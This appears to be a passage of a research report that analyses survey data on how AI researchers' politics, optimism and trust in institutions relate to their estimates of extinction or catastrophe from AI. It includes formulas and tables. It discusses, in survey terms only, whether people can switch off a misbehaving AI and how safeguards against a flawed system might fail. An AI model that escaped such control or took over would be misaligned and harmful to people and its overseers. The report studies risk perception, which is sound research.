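Distrust of large companies could lead liberal scientists to rate the risk of extinction from AI higher. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe involve firms that race to build a powerful system and neglect safety because their rivals do, and someone who already distrusts large companies will find that story easier to believe. The scientists in Bao's study rated "give some people too much power" the most likely of the four risks, with an average of 5.2. Scientists who rated one of the four risks highly also tended to rate the others highly, with an average correlation of about 0.46 (calculated from the published reliability of the index). If ratings of extinction followed the same pattern, liberal scientists would rate it higher as well.

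One researcher in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues expressed both distrust of AI's owners and fear of the technology. The researcher's greatest worry was that AI is "owned and governed by people who are only interested in money and power", but they also said that "more intelligent will likely mean more risk" and that AI focuses on the wrong goals.

Support for regulation might also link the two concerns. A researcher who wants to protect workers and one who wants to prevent extinction can both favour tighter rules for AI companies. But people can support the same law for unrelated reasons, and left-wing researchers do not uniformly support regulation. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should already be regulating AI systems with subjective experience, 41% of researchers agreed and 40% disagreed. Since about 70% of the sample was left of centre, at least a quarter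 of the sample must have been left-of-centre researchers who did not agree.

However, some of the people most concerned about inequality and corporate power think talk of extinction diverts attention from both. O'Donovan and colleagues come close to this view. They write that the field of AI safety has prioritised "existential, long-term and speculative risks" over more immediate risks that fall unequally on different people. They want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Two of their main themes, inequality and the power of a few large companies, are familiar concerns of the left, though they don't present their position as left-wing.

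The philosopher Carissa Véliz raised a similar objection in 2022, after a Google engineer announced that a language model had developed subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues cite her among the critics who called the claim a distraction from more pressing AI risks. Her objection concerned machine consciousness, but it rests on the same reasoning, that dramatic claims about what machines might be or become draw limited attention away from what companies are doing now.

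Researchers who distrust corporations can hold opposite views about the danger of AI itself. One respondent to the UCL survey worried most about what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do with AI. This person was not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and expected people to do the damage with much less intelligent systems. Another respondent, who thought that more intelligence meant more risk, seems to have distrusted companies just as much. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about politics, so we don't know whether either respondent leaned left or right.

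In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, a majority of researchers said the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Yet only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 1% named the loss of human agency. Up to 13% named the concentration of power, inequality, the profit motive or the technology companies. Distrust of industry doesn't make extinction most researchers' main fear, although it could still raise the probability of extinction they would give if asked.

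Bao's questionnaire also included a fifth risk, that AI would "change what it means to be human". It was the most far-reaching of the five and got the lowest average rating (3.8). She dropped it from the index because scientists' answers to it correlated with their ratings of benefits as well as risks. Some of them apparently saw a fundamental change to humanity as partly good, so this item is a poor stand-in for extinction. But it does show that concern about inequality or jobs does not necessarily extend to every larger change that AI might bring.

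### How opposing effects could cancel out

Both arguments could be right about different people. Let *s* be the correlation between conservatism and concern about social harms. In a regression of catastrophe estimates on social concern and politics together, let *b* be the standardised coefficient for social concern and *c* the one for conservatism. The overall correlation between conservatism and the catastrophe estimate is then

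*r* = *bs* + *c*.

Based on Bao's results, *s* is about -0.16. Nobody has measured *b* or *c* among researchers. If *b* were 0.5 (an invented figure) and politics had no other influence, *r* would be -0.08, and conservatives would give slightly lower estimates. But *c* would be positive if liberals were also readier to dismiss extinction as a distraction than conservatives with the same level of social concern. If *c* were 0.08, the two effects would cancel out, and a survey would find no political gap even though politics was influencing estimates in two ways.

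A similar calculation gives the likely size of any political gap in catastrophe estimates, which had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If politics affected these estimates as strongly as it affects Bao's risk ratings, a scientist one step more conservative on both scales would give an estimate about 4 points lower, and the two political extremes would be about 16 points apart. These figures would halve with *b* at 0.5 and *c* at zero. A difference of 2 to 4 points between typical liberals and typical conservatives would be smaller than the five-point shift in the median that AI Impacts produced by rewording its question.

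### The politics of alignment researchers

If fear of extinction were mainly a left-wing view, people who work on preventing a catastrophe should be further to the left than AI researchers in general. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent and only four called themselves conservative. Many of the rest wrote in their own affiliations, which AE Studio grouped as "Other".

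That makes alignment researchers, if anything, less left-wing than the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' sample, about 70% of whom were left of centre. The comparison is rough, because "progressive" and "left of centre" are different labels, and someone who wrote in an unusual affiliation might still have placed themselves on the left of a scale. But the two groups hold very different views of catastrophe. Field asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. The safety group was tiny, but the gap is too wide for a small difference in politics to explain.

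Technical beliefs seem to explain differences in risk estimates better than politics does. Some of the most strongly correlated opinions in Field's survey were that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Left-leaning and right-leaning researchers could agree or disagree with any of these for reasons unrelated to politics.

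AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Around 80% were progressive and two people were conservative, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. This more progressive group rated AI risk a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare, though most still thought it somewhat promising. The ratings measure priorities rather than estimates of risk, and the survey excluded technical alignment researchers, the people most likely to put AI first. Still, the ratings don't suggest that more left-leaning communities focus more on AI catastrophe.

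Recruitment is the weak point of both samples. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and it gave $40 to charity for each eligible person. One reader who had quit the survey partway through objected that it would attract junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This is evidence that most respondents weren't hobbyists, but people who read LessWrong and volunteer for surveys may still differ politically from those who don't.

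### Moral values and support for a pause

AE Studio measured moral values as well as political labels. Its questionnaire scored people on traditionalism (respect for authority, loyalty and social norms), compassion (care for the vulnerable and fairness) and liberty (personal freedom, resistance to excessive government control and the right to personal wealth). Alignment researchers and people in EA both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, with people in EA scoring higher on compassion. Both groups were spread fairly evenly around the middle on liberty, though alignment researchers leaned slightly towards it and people in EA slightly away from it.

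Liberty was also related to one policy opinion. More than 60% of alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a model that predicted these answers from respondents' personality and values significantly better than chance. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the liberty score contributed more to its predictions than any other trait.

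The importance score measures how much the algorithm relied on a trait, but not whether people with that trait were more likely to support or oppose a pause. People who value liberty highly may have opposed a pause because governments would have to enforce it, or supported one because they feared what a few companies would do with very powerful AI. AE Studio thinks the link "makes a good deal of sense" but doesn't say which direction it runs. It has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check the direction.

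Whether someone supports an AI pause doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. A libertarian who puts the probability of extinction at 30% could oppose a pause because they believe a government strong enough to enforce one would itself be dangerous, while someone who puts it at 1% could support a pause to save jobs. AE Studio's published results don't include catastrophe probabilities or show whether progressives view risk differently from other people. There were only four conservatives, too few for a useful comparison.

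People who value individual freedom and distrust government can evidently be either worried or relaxed about AI. Alignment researchers score slightly towards liberty, and most of them want to slow AI down. Among the scientists in Bao's survey, however, economic conservatism, which in the United States usually includes a preference for small government, went with slightly lower perceived risk. Libertarians who see AI mainly as a product will want the state to leave it alone, but their belief in liberty gives them a reason to fear AI if they see it as a potential source of unchecked power over other people.

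### What it would take to find out

Politics would be easier to study than gender, because researchers are spread more evenly across political views, at least between the far left and the centre. About 300 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.16, and about 1,200 would give the same chance of detecting one of 0.08. AI Impacts received 1,321 answers in 2023, so it could have tested for a political effect half as strong as the one in Bao's data by adding one question to its survey.

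A survey would do better to ask about economic and social conservatism separately, because they may not have the same effect on catastrophe estimates. It should also ask how likely respondents think the social harms are, since otherwise two opposing effects could cancel out and look like no effect. And it would have to compare people from the same region, because Asian-educated researchers give higher estimates, which could be mistaken for a political difference.

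## Do technology optimists give lower estimates?

Researchers who expect AI to do good are less likely than others to give extinction a substantial probability, but about half of them still put it at 5% or more. Researchers who expect AI to become very powerful are, if anything, more worried about extinction. People call both groups optimists, so a single question about optimism can mix two beliefs that have opposite effects on the catastrophe estimate. Technology optimism refers only to the belief that technology will do more good than harm.

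### Two beliefs in one estimate

Suppose AI can cause a catastrophe only if it first becomes very powerful. A person's estimate is then the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Two people can give the same estimate of AI catastrophe for different reasons, and a survey that collects only that estimate would record them as agreeing. Someone who is 90% sure that powerful AI will arrive, and who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, has an estimate of 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Someone who gives powerful AI only a 30% chance of arriving, but a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does, has the same estimate, since 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. The first person expects AI to transform the world and mostly trusts the result, while the second thinks the technology is overrated and doesn't trust it.

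If progress in AI convinced both of them that powerful AI was certain, the first person's estimate would rise from 4.5% to 5%, and the second's from 4.5% to 15%.

A very high estimate requires a high probability both that AI will become powerful and that people will fail to control it. Yampolskiy's 99% is possible only if he puts each probability at 99% or more. An estimate near zero needs only one of them to be tiny, so a person can dismiss the risk out of technology optimism, because they trust people to control AI, or because they doubt that AI will ever be powerful.

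The first probability also can't account for the largest disagreements. Raising the chance of powerful AI from 30% to 100% only slightly more than triples an estimate. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts in one forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI was highly likely, so nearly all of the eightfold gap must come from what they thought would happen next.

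*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the estimate further, into four probabilities, but uses illustrative guesses for them because its authors knew of no survey that had asked experts for them. AI Impacts came closest in 2023, when it asked researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report an average probability of 9% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

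That is hard to reconcile with the 16.2% average on the separate extinction question, which didn't ask anyone to assume powerful AI, because the product in the formula can't be larger than either of its factors. Some researchers may think that AI well short of high-level machine intelligence could cause a catastrophe, in which case the formula needs another term. The format probably matters too, since people who must divide 100% among five boxes may put less in the last one than they would if it were the only box. So dividing one published average by another would not give a reliable figure for either belief.

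### Researchers who expect AI to do good

The 2022 survey of NLP researchers allows a simple comparison between optimists and others, though it measured agreement rather than probability. Michael and colleagues asked whether, on net, NLP research "continuing into the future will have a positive impact on the ...", and 87% agreed. Of those who agreed, 32% also thought a nuclear-scale AI catastrophe was plausible this century, compared with 60% of those who disagreed.

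This 28-point gap has a wide margin of error, about 16 points, because only about 40 people expected the field's impact to be neutral or negative. The gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly -0.2, so optimism about the field explains about 4% of the variance, no more than minority status did. Because this group was so small, about three quarters of the people who called a catastrophe plausible were optimistic about their own field.

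Overall, 23% of respondents held both views. Michael and colleagues suggest that these people may think the potential benefits of NLP outweigh plausible threats to civilisation. But respondents could also hold both views because they think a catastrophe is plausible but much less likely than a good outcome. The two statements also cover different technologies, so someone could expect machine translation to do a lot of good and still fear automated decisions in a nuclear command system.

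The AI Impacts survey tested the same belief with stated probabilities. In the question with five outcomes, 68.3% of respondents were net optimists, meaning that they gave the good outcomes more probability than the bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues don't report the matching figure for everyone else, but it must be about 78%, because 57.8% of the whole sample gave at least 5%. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes.

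So net optimists did give lower estimates, by a wide margin. The trouble is that the comparison is partly circular. Let *g* be the probability a researcher gives to the two good outcomes together, *n* the neutral one, *b* the moderately bad one and *e* the extremely bad one. Then

*g* + *n* + *b* + *e* = 100%,

and a net optimist is anyone for whom *g* is greater than *b* + *e*. The probability of an extremely bad outcome, *e*, is therefore part of the definition of optimism. A researcher who puts *e* at 50% or more can't count as a net optimist, however much they like technology.

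The size of this effect is easy to work out for people who have no opinions at all. Suppose they share out the 100% at random and favour none of the five boxes. Every box then has the same variance, *v*. Since the total is fixed, a larger number in one box means smaller numbers elsewhere, and each pair of boxes has a covariance of -*v*/4. Net optimism is the sum of the two good boxes minus the sum of the two bad ones. Its variance comes to 5*v*, and its covariance with the "extremely bad" box is -1.25*v*. The correlation between them is

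−1.25*v* / √(5*v* × *v*) = −0.56.

Even random answers would thus make optimists appear to give much lower catastrophe estimates. Real researchers don't answer at random, so one can't just subtract 0.56 from a real correlation. But the gap between 48% and 78% is weak evidence that a hopeful attitude to technology lowers estimates, because some gap would appear whatever people's attitudes were.

Other questions about AI's overall impact have a milder form of this problem. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone is unlikely to say that its net effect on the world, or on the United States, will be positive.

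### Researchers who expect AI to be powerful

In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. These figures measure main worries rather than probability estimates, but they match what the formula predicts. Someone who doubts that AI will become powerful has little reason to fear extinction and good reason to be annoyed by exaggerated claims.

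The researchers who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. We can't infer from this that the people most afraid of AI want to build it fastest, because about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named a worry other than extinction. Even if the few who feared extinction all wanted to slow down, the group's overall answer would change little.

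Field's survey results suggest that many technology optimists would give lower estimates. Experts who wanted AGI sooner tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they were more confident about keeping control. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who wanted AGI "soon" averaged 3.4 for the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI averaged 1.8.

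Belief in AI's power, by contrast, went with greater concern about catastrophe. AI safety researchers, the most concerned group, averaged 3.57 for the statement that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for engineers and researchers in industry. The safety researchers were also the least likely to think AGI is too far away to worry about. Their group is tiny, so the exact averages mean little, but the differences are large.

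Some people hold both beliefs strongly and still give high estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI mentioned figures of about 10 to 25% in interviews while their companies continued developing AI. All three have a financial interest in the technology, and three examples don't show how common this combination is.

NLP researchers who thought recent progress was leading towards AGI were more likely to call a catastrophe plausible, as were those who expected AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Michael and colleagues use the phrase "LM optimist" for researchers who think that larger language models could solve most problems in the field and perhaps lead to AGI. This is optimism about what the technology can do. Readers who took it to mean confidence that AI will turn out well would wrongly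 expect these researchers to be less likely to call a catastrophe plausible.

Expecting powerful AI sooner doesn't always raise researchers' estimates of extinction risk. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, but the average estimate on the extinction question hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. One reason may be that the question had no deadline, so a researcher who was already sure that powerful AI would come eventually had no need to raise their estimate just because it might come 13 years earlier.

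In the same data, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were more optimistic in both senses but also gave a higher median on the extinction question. They expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the others did. Grace and colleagues report that the Asian-educated group's median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for researchers educated in North America. For a moderately bad outcome, it was 10%, compared with 15%. These are group medians, so the hopeful and fearful researchers within each group may be different people. Still, a region's optimism about AI is evidently a poor guide to how likely its researchers think extinction is.

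People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines may also have given more weight to both extremes. The paper probably swapped two percentages for this group. It reports that 71% gave a substantial probability (about 10% or more) to an extremely bad outcome and 41% to an extremely good one. The 71% figure is contradictory, and if correct it would also mean that almost none of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought a moderate amount gave 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome, since only 38% of the whole sample did.

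Swapping the figures removes both problems. People who had thought a lot would then be slightly more likely than those who had thought little to give a substantial probability to an extremely good outcome (71% against 68%) and to an extremely bad one (41% against 34%). That would make sense if people who think more about powerful AI also tend to expect it to have large effects, good or bad.

### Researchers who expect both benefits and harms

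Bao found almost no relationship between how much benefit scientists expected from AI and how much risk they saw in it. With other traits held fixed, the standardised coefficient linking perceived benefits to perceived risks was -0.04, which was not statistically significant. Scientists who expected more benefit would have seen less risk if their views ran along a single scale from hope to fear, or if they judged both from one overall feeling, as people commonly do.

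The relationship was weak even before she added those other traits. Benefit ratings alone explained 0.8% of the variance in risk ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about -0.09. Correcting for the reliability of the two sets of ratings would move the correlation only to about -0.11, so imprecise measurement doesn't explain the weak relationship.

The two beliefs in the formula offer one explanation. Let *m* be how much difference a scientist thinks AI will make and *h* how hopeful they are about it, and suppose that the two are unrelated. Scientists who think AI will matter should give higher ratings to both its benefits and its risks, while hopeful ones should rate the benefits higher and the risks lower:

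benefit rating = *m* + *h*

risk rating = *m* − *h*

The covariance of the two ratings is then the variance of *m* minus the variance of *h*. It is zero if scientists disagree about how much AI will matter as widely as they disagree about whether it will be good. The ratings will then look unrelated across the sample, even if each scientist has a coherent view.

Bao measured neither *m* nor *h* directly, but some of her other results fit this account. Life scientists rated both the risks and the benefits of AI slightly lower than computer scientists did, and scientists who followed science news closely rated both slightly higher. These effects were small (coefficients of 0.06 or 0.07 in absolute value), but if attitudes ran along a single scale from hope to fear, the two ratings would have moved in opposite directions.

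Bao sorted scientists into five groups by their pattern of answers, a method called latent class analysis. The last two columns show each group's average agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements that were not used in the sorting.

| Group | Share of scientists | Expected benefits | Perceived risks | Society is prepared for AI's potential effects | Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from unknown risks |
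|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | High | High | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| Supportive | 23% | High | Low to medium | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| Skeptical | 21% | Low to medium | High | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| Ambiguous | 9% | Medium | Medium | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Indifferent | 6% | Low to medium | Low to medium | 2.46 | 2.38 |

The ambivalent and supportive groups, which both expected high benefits from AI, made up 64% of the sample. Nearly two thirds of the scientists in these groups (41 out of 64) also saw high risks, compared with 58% of the other scientists (21 out of 36). Expecting high benefits therefore barely predicted whether a scientist also saw high risks.

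Ambivalent scientists were about as hopeful as supportive ones about what AI could do for health, security and the economy, but their views on whether society is prepared for it were closer to those of the skeptics. They were also nearly as sure as the skeptics that AI applications would have unintended consequences (4.43 for ambivalent scientists, 4.58 for skeptics and 3.89 for supporters).

The ambivalent group was almost exactly the same size in Bao's 2025 journal article (40.9%, according to O'Donovan and colleagues), unlike the skeptical and ambiguous groups.

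All these ratings measure risk perception, and Bao's index covers only social harms. A scientist in the supportive group could still put the chance of catastrophe at 20% while one in the skeptical group puts it at zero. Her results do show that people can expect both large benefits and serious harm from AI, and that this is the most common combination among AI scientists.

### Optimism about technology in general

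The findings so far concern hopes for AI, or for one branch of it. No published results from these surveys of researchers compare catastrophe estimates with optimism about technology in general. Measuring general optimism would largely avoid the circularity, because a person's opinion of vaccines or nuclear power doesn't restate their estimate of AI catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose "optimism" as one of five characteristics that might go with particular worries, but they report no result for it. They do report that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and that 9%, well over 300 people, thought the risks were greater. With a group of this size, a difference of about two percentage points in how often optimists and pessimists named existential risk would be statistically significant. This comparison would require no new survey, but it would cover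 optimism about AI rather than technology in general, and top worries rather than probabilities.

The closest measure of general attitudes to progress is agreement with a statement in Field's survey that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17% agreed. Average agreement out of 5 was 2.14 among safety researchers, 2.29 among academics and 1.86 among people in industry. These averages are close, although the same groups differed widely on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. People in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that experts can dismiss catastrophic risks without objecting to safety work.

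Research on another technology also gives little reason to expect a simple link between optimism and lower risk estimates. Bao cites a study of nanotechnology in which scientists from different fields largely agreed about the benefits but disagreed about the risks, which they had studied to different degrees. Physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists saw the two as comparable.

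A good test would be to ask AI researchers for the two probabilities in the formula and for their opinions of several unrelated technologies. It would also need to record gender, since men are more hopeful about AI than women are. If general optimism lowers catastrophe estimates, it should do so mainly by lowering the probability of catastrophe given powerful AI. But if optimism also makes people expect faster progress, it could raise the other probability, and the final estimate might hardly change.

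## Does trust in science, companies or governments go with lower estimates?

No known survey relates researchers' trust in any institution to their estimates of AI catastrophe. The only indirect evidence comes from comparing groups of researchers, and the groups that trust AI companies more do not give lower estimates. Scientists who think their profession knows what is good for the public see slightly less risk in AI than other scientists do, but the risks in question are social harms such as inequality and job losses.

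### How trust enters an estimate

Someone who expects institutions to notice and fix dangerous failures should give a lower chance of disaster. Suppose that powerful AI arrives, and let *f* be the probability that developers build a system with a potentially catastrophic flaw. Let *c* be the probability that the company fails to fix the flaw in time, and *g* the probability that governments then fail to step in. The probability of catastrophe, given powerful AI, is

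*f* × *c* × *g*.

Trust in science mainly lowers *f*, because people who trust researchers may expect them to work out how to build safe systems. Trust in AI companies lowers *c*, and trust in governments lowers *g*. Trust in international bodies could lower both *c* and *g*, because an agreement between countries would extend the rules to foreign companies, and companies that didn't fear being overtaken by foreign rivals would have more time for testing.

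If *f* is 40% and companies and governments each miss half of the flaws they could have dealt with, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%. For someone who trusts companies more and puts *c* at 10%, it is 2%. For someone who already trusts governments and puts *g* at 10%, the same extra trust in companies lowers the estimate by less, from 2% to 0.4%.

People may also disagree about whether the safeguards would fail together. If regulators learn about flaws only from the companies, a company that hides a flaw defeats both safeguards. In the first example, *g* would then be 100% and the estimate would double to 20%.

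Trust can mean confidence in an institution's intentions or in its competence, and a person may have one without the other. A university expert told McClain and colleagues that AI regulation was very important, but said of congressional hearings that "they don't understand it at all". Someone who is confident in a government's competence could give a higher estimate of catastrophe if they think the government would use AI to build dangerous weapons.

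Trust in technical control is different from trust in institutions, because an engineer could be sure that an AI's off switch works and still doubt that a company would use it on a profitable product. Average agreement with Field's statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 2.93 out of 5 among academics and 1.29 among AI safety researchers.

### Deference to scientists

Bao measured deference to scientific authority by asking AI scientists to rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 5. They tended to disagree that "scientists know best what is good for the public" (average 2.50). They were almost neutral on whether scientists should be able to do research without consulting the public (2.90), and leaned towards agreeing that scientists should act on their own judgement and win people over if necessary (3.53).

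These statements work well as a single scale in surveys of the public, but they worked poorly as one among scientists. Their reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing, was only 0.48, which implies an average correlation of about 0.24 between any two statements. Bao therefore used only the first statement.

Agreement with that statement was associated with slightly lower perceived risk (standardised coefficient -0.09) and slightly higher perceived benefit (0.09), with politics, news use and the other traits held fixed. The predicted risk rating is 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale for people who gave the highest answer than for those who gave the lowest, about half the gap between the political extremes. If the same coefficient applied to catastrophe estimates, a researcher whose agreement was one standard deviation stronger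 than an otherwise identical colleague's would give an estimate about 2 percentage points lower.

The low reliability makes it hard to judge how strong this relationship is. If all three statements reflect one underlying attitude, a single statement measures it imprecisely, and the true coefficient could be around twice as large (0.09 / √0.24 = 0.18). But scientists may have no such general attitude, in which case the result applies only to this statement. Supporters and skeptics of AI also differed more on the statement Bao kept (0.50 points) than on the other two (0.20 and 0.26), so either of those might have given a weaker result.

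The respondents were also scientists rating other scientists, so their agreement may partly reflect confidence in themselves and their colleagues, which isn't the same as a layperson's trust in experts.

By contrast, belief in science as a way of knowing was the strongest predictor of perceived benefit in Bao's regression (0.22) but had no significant association with perceived risk (-0.03). Bao measured this belief with two statements, that science is the best way to understand the world and that it is society's best way of producing reliable knowledge. The result makes sense, because someone who trusts scientific methods has reason to expect AI research to succeed without necessarily expecting people to use the results well.

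### Confidence that society is prepared

Scientists who saw high risks differed from those who saw lower risks more in their views of society's preparations than in their deference. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. The high-risk averages combine Bao's ambivalent and skeptical groups, and the lower-risk averages combine her supportive and indifferent groups, weighted by group size.

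| Statement | High perceived risk | Lower perceived risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society is prepared for AI's potential effects | 1.84 | 2.57 | 0.73 |
| Existing regulations for AI applications are sufficient | 2.08 | 2.57 | 0.49 |
| Existing regulations for AI research are sufficient | 2.60 | 2.93 | 0.33 |
| Scientists know best what is good for the public | 2.42 | 2.65 | 0.23 |
| Science is the best way to understand the world | 3.96 | 4.04 | 0.08 |

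The gap on society's preparedness is about three times as large as the gap on deference. This is consistent with people seeing less risk when they expect society to cope. But the causation could easily run the other way, because a scientist who expects AI to do great harm will find rules inadequate that a less worried colleague finds sufficient. The statements also don't specify who should prepare, so they can't be used to separate trust in companies from trust in governments.

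### Which institutions researchers trust

The most detailed figures on trust date from autumn 2019, when Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust").

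| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | 2.12 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| Government of the country where they do research | 1.33 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Military of the country where they do research | 0.83 |
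| Facebook | 0.58 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the neutral scientific organisations researchers trusted most played a relatively small role in developing or managing AI. The survey question asked researchers to imagine that the United Nations had influence, so they could trust it a fair amount and still expect no protection from it. A catastrophe estimate should depend on the organisations that have power over AI, and researchers trusted most of those organisations less.

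The published average for technology companies, 0.98, is a poor measure of trust in the firms leading AI development because it includes three Chinese companies with very low scores. Without them, the average is about 1.2. OpenAI's score dates from shortly after the company announced that it would stop being a pure non-profit, so it isn't much evidence of how far people trust the company today.

Later surveys have covered trust in companies and governments in general. Of the US-based experts McClain and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. Distrust was higher among the public (59% for companies and 62% for the government), and the public's figure for the government had risen to 67% by 2026 (The Next Web, 2026).

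Trust in government can also change quickly with the party in power. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats among the public lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center. By March 2025, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in it. The experts answered before the 2024 election, so their views of the government may have changed too. If trust in government affects catastrophe estimates, a change of president might change some people's estimates without any news about AI.

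In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI, which is close to asking whether others should defer to them. Similar shares of researchers in companies, universities and the public sector agreed. The team does not report whether those who agreed were more or less likely to name existential risk as their main worry.

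Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was to manage 13 problems, including keeping AI aligned with human values, but did not ask for a catastrophe estimate. Comparing the importance ratings with trust would be difficult because each researcher saw only five problems and five organisations. Only about 50 people would have rated both Google and alignment, for example. The team promised respondents privacy and has not released the individual answers, so other researchers can't attempt the comparison.

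### Do more trusting groups give lower estimates?

In a survey of experts by McClain and colleagues, 39% of those at private companies lacked confidence that companies would act responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Yet in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median catastrophe estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. If trust in companies strongly lowered estimates, people in industry should have given lower estimates than academics.

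The comparison has weaknesses. AI Impacts surveyed researchers around the world, while the experts in the other survey all lived in the United States. A median can also hide a small difference when many people choose round numbers. People in industry may also expect more powerful AI, which would raise their estimates and offset the effect of trusting their employers.

Company researchers may not have trusted the industry more than academics did in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that company researchers gave OpenAI an average trust rating of 1.21, compared with 1.55 from academics, and Google 1.25, compared with 1.40. Only 19 to 38 company researchers rated each firm, so neither difference is statistically significant. The survey also asked about individual firms rather than "US companies". A Google employee rating Facebook is judging a competitor, but one rating "US companies" is partly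 judging their own employer.

The region with the most trust in companies also had the highest catastrophe estimates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia rated their trust in OpenAI at 1.76 on average, compared with 1.44 for those educated in North America and 1.36 for those educated in Europe. They also trusted Google, Microsoft and Apple more. In 2023, the median catastrophe estimate among Asian-educated researchers was twice that of the other two groups. The trust ratings and catastrophe estimates come from different people, four years apart, and more trusting researchers might still give lower estimates within each region. Still, trust in companies can't explain why estimates differ between regions.

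Women who work on AI tend to be warier of it. Michael and colleagues suggested that women and minorities in NLP doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology, which could explain this. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found that men trusted the organisations 0.12 points more on the 0 to 3 scale than women and others did, after adjusting for region and workplace. The direction fits the suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 91% of the respondents were men.

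### When trust raises the estimate

A person may fear AI because they trust the scientists who warn about it. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bao had finished her survey a year earlier, so the link between deference to scientists and lower perceived risk might be weaker today, or reversed.

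General trust in scientists doesn't settle which way an estimate should move, because prominent scientists disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, at about 50%, while LeCun's estimate is effectively zero. Suppose a researcher gives weight *w* to a trusted colleague's estimate and the rest to their own:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × colleague's estimate

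A researcher who starts at 5% and gives another scientist's estimate a weight of 20% would move up to 14% by trusting Hinton, but only down to 4% by trusting LeCun. Most researchers start with low estimates, so a warning can move them much further than reassurance can. Even if they trusted worried and unworried scientists equally, their average estimate would rise.

Trust in companies can also raise estimates. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would raise that estimate if they believed the figures given by Altman, Amodei and Musk, which range from about 10 to 25%. Believing the companies' predictions about how powerful their systems will become would raise it too.

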